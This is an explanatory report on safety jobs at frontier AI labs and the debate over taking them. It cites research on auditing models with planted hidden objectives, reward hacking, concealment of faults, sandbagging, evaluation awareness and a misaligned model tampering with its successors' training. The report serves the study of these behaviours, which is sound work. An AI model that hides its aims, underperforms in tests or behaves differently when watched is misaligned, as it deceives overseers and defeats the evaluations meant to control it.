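# Safety-relevant jobs inside frontier AI labs: safety research, red-teaming, evaluation policy, lobbying and information security

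## The jobs and where they sit in a lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Most of their employees build the models, run the computers behind them or sell access to them. A smaller group works to make a catastrophe less likely. This group includes researchers who study how to make models behave as intended, testers who attack models before release, staff who write and apply the release rules, security engineers who protect models from theft, investigators who look for misuse, and policy staff who deal with governments.

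*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places some of these jobs among the highest-impact anywhere for people who suit them. Critics answer that the jobs change little or help companies build dangerous systems faster. The dispute is about whether these jobs lower the risk of a catastrophe and whether the labs employ too few people to do them.

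### What could go wrong

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers don't write these numbers by hand. A computer adjusts them during training until the program does well on the text and tasks it is given. Developers therefore can't tell what a finished model will do just by reading its weights, and have to test it. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the lab.

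Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly covers existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Such harm could come about in three main ways.

One risk is misuse by people with ordinary access. Anthropic worries that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It also worries that a model might stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon. Such a weapon could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

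Another is theft, because anyone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards and use the model for anything. The thief may be an outsider or an employee, and security staff use the term "insider threat" for theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without the weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers.

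The remaining danger is a model that acts against its instructions. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, because their staff already rely on models for research. A misaligned model used in that research could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, even before its own public release.

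### From training plan to release

The work begins before a model is trained. Each of the three labs has a safety framework, a set of written rules that links levels of capability to required safeguards. These are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. At Google DeepMind, the *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* defines thresholds and writes updates to Google's framework. At OpenAI, the *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* works out how a model could cause severe harm through biology, cyberattack or loss of control, and checks that the company's tests cover those paths.

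Once training begins, security engineers have to protect the model's weights from theft for as long as the weights are valuable. At OpenAI, the team hiring a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* protects the computing clusters, from the hardware and its firmware up to the storage that holds the weights. Typical projects are encrypting checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and isolating networks. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* writes rules that flag suspicious access by employees, and gives technical evidence to the human resources and legal departments when they investigate.

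Safety researchers shape the model's behaviour in training. At OpenAI, a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* works on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The researcher collects incidents in which an agent did something harmful, turns them into tests and training data, and measures whether the next version does better. OpenAI's careers page also advertises for researchers to study models' internal workings (interpretability) and whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

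A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could give serious help with a catastrophic act or carry one out itself. Red-teaming is broader, and involves staff deliberately attacking their own model or systems to find failures before others do. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is a small research group whose focus for 2026, according to *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, is self-improving and highly autonomous AI. Google DeepMind recruits for similar work under the title *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind*. Testers also attack the safeguards around a model, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past those safeguards. Anthropic wants its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

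Someone then has to assemble the results into a case for or against release. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* tracks which obligations each model triggers, collects the security and safeguards reviews before a launch, and manages the risk reports through to publication. Another Anthropic employee edits those reports and is responsible for challenging unsound safety arguments. Part of this work becomes public in the system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

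After a model is released, the work shifts to preventing misuse. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of defence: limits on who gets what kind of access, automatic classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the same traffic, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, with human reviewers for difficult cases. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* post is for engineers who protect the Gemini models against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, on a team within Gemini Safety. OpenAI's openings include a cyber operations lead for "critical harm" and a technical threat investigator.

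Policy staff are somewhat separate from this sequence because they work on rules for every lab's models. In September 2026, OpenAI's Global Affairs department was hiring an external affairs associate in Washington, a specialist in standards for agents, and regional leads for South America and for central and eastern Europe. Anthropic describes policy advocacy as one way to spread safeguards that it will not commit to adopting alone. It has also promised to give policymakers recommendations for detecting new biological and chemical threats early. Selling to governments is a different job, which OpenAI assigns to a separate department, OpenAI for Gov.

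### Who can stop what

These groups of jobs recruit different kinds of people and have different powers. Job adverts usually name the department but not the manager, so the reporting lines below stop at the department. The last column is partly inferred from the tasks.

| Family | Skills | Place in the lab | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Strong research or machine-learning engineering; OpenAI requires no earlier safety work | OpenAI: Safety Systems, Alignment | Changes how a model behaves; advises on release |
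| Red-teaming and evaluation | Designing AI experiments in Python; Google DeepMind prefers a doctorate | Anthropic: Policy; OpenAI's cyber red-teamer: Intelligence & Investigations | Advises |
| Release rules | OpenAI: threat modelling or risk analysis; Anthropic: eight years of running compliance or governance programmes; Google DeepMind: a doctorate or equivalent, and three years of safety or governance research | OpenAI: Preparedness, within Safety Systems | Judges safeguards; advises on release |
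| Information security | Cloud and data-centre security; for insider threats, five years in detection or insider risk | OpenAI: Security | Can restrict access to weights |
| Misuse safeguards and enforcement | Training language models, knowledge of adversarial attacks | Google DeepMind: Gemini Safety; OpenAI: Trust & Safety, Security | Can block requests or users |
| Government policy | Job titles point to regional politics and technical standards | OpenAI: Global Affairs | Advises and lobbies |

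Security engineers come closest to having a veto, though over who can access a model, not whether it is released. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, anyone seeking access to the model weights would need a justification and a colleague's approval, and the security team would review every infrastructure change. Labs differ in how much protection they think a given model needs. They often describe it using the security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, which range from SL1 (protection against amateur attackers) to SL5 (protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

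Staff who apply the release rules can influence decisions, but none of the descriptions below gives them the final say. OpenAI wants its threat modeler to explain to colleagues when and why an expensive safeguard is worth having. Google DeepMind's research scientist assesses whether safeguards are adequate for deployment and presents that assessment in the launch process. Anthropic expects its program manager to "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic" when a launch date conflicts with a safety obligation, and to bring in the policy's owners when a decision is needed. Even OpenAI's head of preparedness, who sets risk thresholds, does work that "feeds directly into decisions" on release, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

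At the top of a lab, who holds authority depends on how the company is governed. Anthropic's board approves new versions of its scaling policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects the majority of that board. After the planned share offering, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or reject the reviewers. An employee who suspects a breach of the scaling policy can report it to people with authority through internal channels, under rules against retaliation, but those people decide what to do about it.

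### Other work under the name of safety

"Safety" in a job title often refers to ordinary product harms, such as injuries, fraud, abusive content and damage to a user's mental health, rather than to catastrophes. OpenAI's openings in September 2026 included a child safety enforcement specialist, an engineer for the well-being of young users, analysts who police advertisements and a safety engineer for robots. These jobs deal with harms that can be grave and very common. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about severe mental distress. But a company can observe, count and correct harms to individuals after the event. The labs write separate rules for catastrophes because those might allow no correction. Anthropic, for example, leaves most other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

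Departments do not divide neatly along this line. OpenAI's Trust & Safety department hires for both critical-harm operations and advertising support. Its Security department employs privacy engineers and network engineers alongside people who protect model weights. To tell whether a job concerns catastrophic risk, one has to look at the threats its holder works on.

Most jobs at a lab fall outside both kinds of safety. OpenAI listed 817 openings, of which 15 were in the Safety Systems and Alignment departments. Many of the others were for sales staff, data-centre engineers, chip designers and product developers. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI, either by improving the models or by making the company more successful.

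The boundary with this larger group is also unclear. OpenAI wants its agent safety researchers to reduce severe unintended outcomes while preserving an agent's ability to act autonomously, and has them work closely with the teams that increase capability. Google DeepMind says the goal of its misuse defences is to "de-risk model launches". An effective safeguard makes a model both less dangerous and easier to sell, and much of the disagreement about these jobs is about which effect is larger.

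### What evidence can settle

No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so nobody can compare labs by how many they have prevented. All the evidence on the first question is indirect, and each kind misses something different.

A central idea in judging whether a job helps is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. That difference may be small if the next applicant is equally good. Argument can establish what would have to be true for a job to help, but finding out how good the next applicant is, or whether managers listen to whoever gets the post, takes evidence.

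Experiments can show that a safety technique changes a model's behaviour under known conditions, but not whether it will work on a more capable model or one that can recognise a test. Red-teaming can reveal real flaws, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something. The most telling evidence about release rules is what a company did when its own rules would have delayed or blocked a launch, and outsiders seldom see the discussion that led to that decision.

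Security analysts can map the ways an attacker could copy a model's weights, even if they don't know how often anyone tries. Recorded incidents are an uneven sample because skilled thieves may go unnoticed and successful defences rarely make the news. Public records of lobbying, such as spending, letters and positions on bills, can show what a company asked for openly but not what its staff said in private meetings.

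People who have worked inside a lab can describe pressures that don't appear in any document, but they may own shares in the company or have left it angry. Embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation and have access inside a lab to assess its safety work, have less of a personal stake but still depend on the lab for what they see. Headcounts show how big the teams are, but a team is too small only if important work goes undone for lack of people. Judging whether these jobs are understaffed therefore also requires evidence about which tasks are waiting and why. The cause might equally be a lack of computing power, too little time before a launch or executives' unwillingness to act.

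## Arguments for and against taking such a job

The case for taking a safety job at a lab depends on four conditions all being true. The work must address a real cause of catastrophe, and the lab must be a good place to do it. The benefit must outweigh any help the job gives to the development of dangerous AI. The person hired must also add something that the next applicant wouldn't. Someone can think alignment research is vital and still turn down a lab's offer because one of the other conditions fails.

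### Reducing risk from inside

80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to rewrite its guide to lab jobs because the events of the previous year had made its staff more concerned about them. The new version, published that August, lists no substantial revision since. It still recommends four kinds of work: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, the design of release policies, and information security. 80,000 Hours argues that nobody yet has an alignment method that will keep working as models grow more powerful, that rules inside and outside the companies may fail to contain the risks, and that criminals can steal or misuse models. It says people in these roles can reduce risk even if their employer as a whole increases it, because the roles address these specific weaknesses.

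The usual presumption is that joining a harmful organisation does harm, because an employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepts the presumption as a first approximation but thinks it fails when an employee's own work counteracts the harm strongly enough. He believes this is true of some safety researchers he knows, including some at organisations he considers more harmful than Anthropic. He calls this an intuition and has no calculation to support it.

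The employer matters more for some of these jobs than for others. An evaluator's warning does nothing unless a manager acts on it, but encrypting a model's weights helps protect them whether or not the chief executive cares about safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful models does good however irresponsible the company is. One reason to think so is that a dangerous model is worse in the hands of many thieves than in those of one careless company. But good security also protects a careless lab's lead over its rivals, and it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that the lab causes with its own model.

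Working inside a lab has practical advantages. Lab researchers can get stronger models, more computing power and better information than most outsiders. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), that a safety idea helps little until somebody works out the details of putting it into the product, and that lab staff are the ones in a position to do that.

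These advantages matter more for some projects than others. Todd and his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, agreed that interpretability researchers can still learn a great deal from models anyone can download, because even those are poorly understood. The advantages matter more for studying how the newest models misbehave, since bad behaviour sometimes appears suddenly from one generation to the next. Todd also credited Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with helping to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its safeguards. He would want anyone joining a lab to have a concrete plan and a reason it has to happen there.

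### A few people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that safety staff may matter most where they have the least support. He imagines a lab in a great hurry, where the leaders say they care about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously, and ten employees do. The ten have little political capital, and the most they can achieve is to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

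Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictures the group having 3 percent of the company's computing power. The measures also can't slow colleagues down, because managers will remove anything that does. Even so, he thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and he wants every major developer to have at least a few. His argument relies on diminishing returns, because the first people to arrive can take the easiest and most valuable opportunities, while at a lab with many safety staff somebody has probably taken those already. According to a comment below the essay, the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice anyway.

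Several commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought Shlegeris was far too optimistic about what the ten could get done. One wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder, since even a simple check means asking busy colleagues for information. The main exception they could think of was after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own use of its models.

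The same commenter also thought the essay's computing budget was too generous. Ten people among 1,000 researchers would get 1 percent if it were divided by headcount, but the commenter estimated about 0.3 percent, because the company would find their work less useful than anyone else's. The commenter thought this was still enough for useful safety research. Others suggested that managers might restrict access to sensitive projects or learn to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. A defender of the essay conceded that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers.

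Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, which gives the doubters some support. He thinks most people should work somewhere whose mission they share, but that the rare person who can stand the friction should consider a lab they disagree with. Diminishing returns are a good reason to expect the first few safety staff to matter more than the hundredth, if they have the same freedom to act. They probably won't have that freedom at a careless lab, so an additional person is likely to have the least influence where they are most needed.

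### Changing what other labs do

A lab's safety staff could also reduce risk at other companies. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made this case in an interview that July with Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said a leading lab can help in three ways. It can develop safety measures that require so little money or effort that competitors have little reason not to copy them. It can gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so rivals have to become more responsible to compete for staff. And it can publish evidence about how powerful models behave, which is useful whatever its competitors do.

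Karnofsky's model for this is a campaign for farm animals. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, funded advocates who asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and the protests were bad publicity. He estimated adherence to the pledges at about half, perhaps more, and called the programme Open Philanthropy's most successful. He believes many similar measures for AI would make the world safer without making a company lose the race. He also said that only government policy could make the risk really low.

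The comparison is helpful, but outsiders won the egg pledges, so it supports outside pressure at least as well as work inside labs. Karnofsky answers that someone first has to work out which measures are cheap and effective, and that lab staff are well placed to do so. A more serious difference is that egg pledges help many hens even when only partly kept, whereas a single careless lab might cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks partial adoption would still matter, because the models of several responsible companies could help detect and counter a rogue one.

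Labs seem to copy one another. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within the following year. This shows that the type of document spread, but not whether the companies changed their conduct.

Critics reply that a lab has to stay near the front to have this kind of influence, and that by competing it pushes everyone to go faster. Karnofsky rejected this in his interview with Wiblin, saying it assumes that the companies would all like to slow down and are racing only because the others are. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care, and would celebrate if Anthropic left. He expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off overall. This is a forecast about how rivals would behave, and no lab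 has tested it by withdrawing.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with more doubt. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser world would not let any company try. He still believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab can do valuable things that outsiders can't, such as studying frontier models and sharing what it finds. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he thinks the comparison has to include what its employees would otherwise be doing, and he is wary of any scenario that depends on the company doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

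He also acknowledges an objection to his own job, which is that writing better instructions won't help much if the main danger is a model that disobeys them. He gives this some weight, but thinks a model might also do great harm by following badly written instructions, and that the content of the instructions could affect whether training makes a model obey them at all. The instructions also matter for other dangers, such as a power-seeking person misusing the model.

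Some people think the priority should be to halt or restrain AI development, and that people should do this work outside the companies that need restraining. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause would mostly give safety research more time, so somebody still has to do that research. He adds that labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. One commenter found these replies much weaker than the objections and thought Carlsmith should be campaigning for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently.

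These advocates are closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Carlsmith worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

### Speeding up AI

The most common objection to these jobs is that safety work makes AI advance faster. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Most researchers regard RLHF as an alignment technique because it makes models follow instructions better. It also makes them much more useful, which attracts customers and investors whose money pays for more powerful models. 80,000 Hours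 accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field and left less time to prepare for the dangers. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but has no measurement of either effect.

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of written answers from experts, several people explained why they disagree about this. One warned that some alignment problems can only be solved slowly, however many people work on them. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve now, or 10 once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) exists. If humanity could survive only five years after AGI arrived, researchers would have to start well beforehand, and anything that brought AGI closer would leave them less time. Another expert pointed out that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later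 problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The replies mostly argue that safety work speeds up AI development only a little. One expert argued that aligning a language model doesn't noticeably improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which many people think is what makes a model dangerous. Work on training large models more efficiently does far more to bring AGI closer.

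Another argument for taking such a job is that few people work on safety. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, and that between 100,000 and a million work on making it more capable. On those figures, one person makes up at least 50 times as large a share of the safety workforce as of the capabilities workforce. But headcount is a poor guide to influence, because someone who invents a technique as important as RLHF could speed up the field more than thousands of ordinary engineers.

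Another reply is that faster AI progress may not be bad. If research slows while chip production keeps growing, a later breakthrough could make use of a large stock of unused computing power and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility, known as a hardware overhang, but still thinks it reasonable to avoid work that primarily speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It also warns that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk.

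Todd thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who consider alignment research close to hopeless want an indefinite pause and see a lab's safety team as at best a distraction. Those who expect humanity to survive, and want to improve the odds, are much more in favor of lab jobs. Estimating how much one researcher speeds up AI wouldn't settle this disagreement.

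### Credibility, money and colleagues

A well-known safety researcher who joins a lab may make outsiders trust it more than they should. Carlsmith tries to limit this by saying publicly where he disagrees with Anthropic. He is more worried about misalignment than he believes its typical employee is, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. Before he joined, the company agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, though it must approve what he publishes about his own work there. This is a reasonable answer for one prominent writer, but it does little about the general impression that hundreds of less visible staff create by accepting the job.

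Hiring so many people concerned about safety also leaves fewer of them to work elsewhere. A commenter on the video channel announcement *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging ethically motivated people to join companies had weakened academia's role as an independent critic and adviser to governments. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and that his own move there makes this slightly worse. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks and nonprofits as alternatives, though government institutes can't match the labs' salaries.

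Those salaries usually come partly in shares. An employee who owns shares in a lab loses money if safety problems delay a product, and companies often structure pay to reward people for staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith notes that anyone who invests in AI companies has a similar conflict of interest, but concedes that an employee with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of those shares much more directly.

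Even without a financial incentive, colleagues may change a person's views. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. Another could imagine someone joining a lab to learn, making friends there and eventually deciding that the risks were overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

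The usual advice is to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave and review the decision regularly. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the employee's own judgement, which may have changed. New employees can't solve this by promising never to change their minds, because their colleagues might be right. Carlsmith refuses to make that promise. Todd suggests that people be suspicious from the start if they conclude that taking a prestigious, well-paid job is the most useful thing they can do.

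Working at a lab can also create opportunities to criticise or regulate it. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, written partly for current lab staff, cites OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. It also mentions Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours picked these examples because they went well, so they can't show how often lab jobs lead to such outcomes.

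### What difference one hire makes

A person's counterfactual impact in a safety job depends on who would otherwise be hired. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the work lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10 in a million but also raises it by 3 in a million by speeding up AI, for a net reduction of 7 in a million.

Suppose the lab's next choice would do 80 percent as much of both. That person would lower the risk by 5.6 in a million, so hiring the better candidate lowers it by only a further 1.4 in a million. If the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, the hire lowers the risk by the full 7 in a million. The table repeats the calculation for a job that speeds up AI more and raises the risk by 12 in a million.

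| Risk the job adds by speeding up AI | Net effect of the job | Effect of the hire if the next candidate would do 80% as much | Effect of the hire if the post would stay empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | Lowers risk by 7 | Lowers risk by 1.4 | Lowers risk by 7 |
| 12 in a million | Raises risk by 2 | Raises risk by 0.4 | Raises risk by 2 |

In this example, being replaceable makes a person's effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or harmful. On these numbers, saying that someone else would do a harmful job anyway is only a partial excuse, because the better candidate still does more damage than the next one would.

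80,000 Hours also argues that a job offer is some evidence that a person will do the work better than the runner-up, so taking the job could do more harm if the work is harmful. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. It also sees a strong moral case for refusing harmful work even if the harm would happen anyway. It concludes that replaceability is too hard to model to play much part in the decision.

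The example assumes that the next candidate would do the same share of the good and of the harm, but real candidates may differ in what they care about. Suppose that the job adds 12 in a million to the risk by speeding up AI, and that a concerned applicant would do enough good to remove 10. The runner-up is an equally fast engineer with little interest in catastrophes, who would do all of the harm but only half of the good. The concerned applicant would then raise the risk by 2 in a million and the runner-up by 7. Hiring the concerned applicant therefore leaves the risk 5 in a million lower than hiring the runner-up would, even though the job raises the risk either way.

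Taking a job that lowers the risk can also leave the world worse off, if the runner-up would have lowered it more. In the job that adds only 3, suppose that the runner-up would do as much good but add only 2 by speeding up AI. The runner-up would then lower the risk by 8, while the first applicant would lower it by 7. Applicants rarely know anything about the runner-up, and they have a motive to imagine someone less careful than themselves.

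The calculation also leaves out the applicant's other options and what the runner-up would do instead. If the applicant could lower the risk by 3 in a million at a nonprofit that has nobody else to hire, a lab job that lowers it by 1.4 in a million is the wrong choice. The runner-up might join another safety team or work on making models more powerful.

The effects of different jobs also don't simply add up. Good tests are worth less if a thief can steal the model, and the tenth person on a team usually contributes less than the first. Junior staff may have little direct effect. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (2023), the original edition of the guide, suggested that the skills and contacts they gain are probably more important. Above all, nobody can measure a change in risk as small as 10 in a million.

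### What the expert surveys can show

80,000 Hours based its advice partly on three surveys. For the first, published as *Anonymous advice*, it approached the 22 people it thought would be best informed, knowing that they held a range of views. It asked them to summarize their thinking on whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance AI's capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours printed their answers anonymously with minor edits. The guide doesn't give the size or results of the two follow-up surveys.

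The question was about jobs that make AI more capable, including jobs people take to learn. The answers apply to a safety researcher's job only to the extent that the job also speeds up AI or exposes the researcher to the same colleagues and incentives.

The answers ranged widely. One expert thought that most people early in their careers should probably take a lab job if it suited them, because the good from what they learned would outweigh the harm from their small contribution. Another said there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and that publishing capability advances was unacceptable in that situation. A third listed considerations of similar weight on both sides and advised against being confident in any answer.

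These replies don't show how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, wanted a range of opinion, and got no answer from half of them. Other surveys have similar limits. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* covers 44 replies from about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and warns that their opinions may have affected who responded. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews, cautions that participants who didn't express a view may not reject it, because not every topic came up in every conversation. People who expect AGI to be far away are also less likely to work on AI safety, as a commenter on *Survey of AI safety* noted, so any poll of the field leans towards alarm.

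A sample like this can show that informed people hold a view and why they hold it. It is also useful when people who disagree about the main question share a worry. Experts who were fairly open to lab jobs warned that the environment changes people's opinions, and experts with quite different views on capabilities research were concerned about publishing its results. Anonymity lets people criticise a company they depend on, but readers can't tell which of the eleven experts worked for a lab or owned shares in one.

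## Safety research: what controlled experiments show

Safety researchers at labs mostly develop methods for training bad behaviour out of a model or for finding bad behaviour that training missed. They can test a method experimentally by applying it to a model with a known fault and counting how often it finds or removes the fault. Such experiments are better evidence of whether the work succeeds than expert opinion is, but they cover only faults that somebody has already thought of.

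### Searching for planted faults

An alignment audit is a search for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend. To test auditors' skill, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. An ordinary model is a poor test because nobody knows what the auditors should find. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a model with a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. They had also trained it to conceal that aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

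People can't play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic then built AI agents to do the searching. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88 percent of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

Sheshadri and colleagues then made a much larger set of targets. They chose 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, faked solutions to impossible programming problems, and unfailing praise for Anthropic researchers. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models in all.

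An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
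| A second AI model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The tools helped mostly with models that were trained on descriptions of their behaviour. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which were trained on example conversations and then given the stricter training against confessing.

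Interpretability tools, which work on a model's internals, did worse than the best prompting tools. The interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models but lowered it on the models with stricter training. Sometimes a tool produced a good clue that the agent didn't use. One tool picked up signs of competitive programming inside a model that faked programming solutions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed the clue. However, faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a fault tends to leave clear traces.

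*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined a harder problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. This could lead a lab to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and tried to mislead the other team.

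The auditors had 160 person-hours and judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly, still worse than chance.

Training on a single worked answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. A lab doesn't need that proof to assess how dangerous a model is, because it can give every model this brief training before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. They caution that the method may work less well on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons, and that one contest with one team of auditors can't establish a success rate.

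### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues coined the term in 2025, when they showed that frontier models could distinguish records of tests from records that resembled ordinary use. Researchers have since found the same ability in open-weight and proprietary models. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

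Experiments on training are particularly hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives its user in 20 out of 100 tests before some safety training and in 2 out of 100 afterwards. The training may have removed most of the tendency to deceive, or it may have made the model better at recognizing tests, in which case the model may still deceive people everywhere else.

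Researchers can try to separate them by altering the model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a report by Hua and colleagues (2025) that this could make a model's answers in tests more like those it would give in normal use. The method requires access to the model's internals, so researchers studying a proprietary model usually need to work at the lab or have its permission. A simpler precaution is to reject any training method that makes a model mention tests more often. This keeps the problem from getting worse, but doesn't address awareness that the model already has or doesn't express.

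### AI agents as safety researchers

Labs have begun to hand some of this research to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A small model labels a set of training examples, some of them incorrectly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels and perform as well as if they had all been correct.

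The score is the share of the gap between the two that the larger model closes. If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the larger one would reach 80 percent after learning from correct labels, a result of 75 percent scores 0.75.

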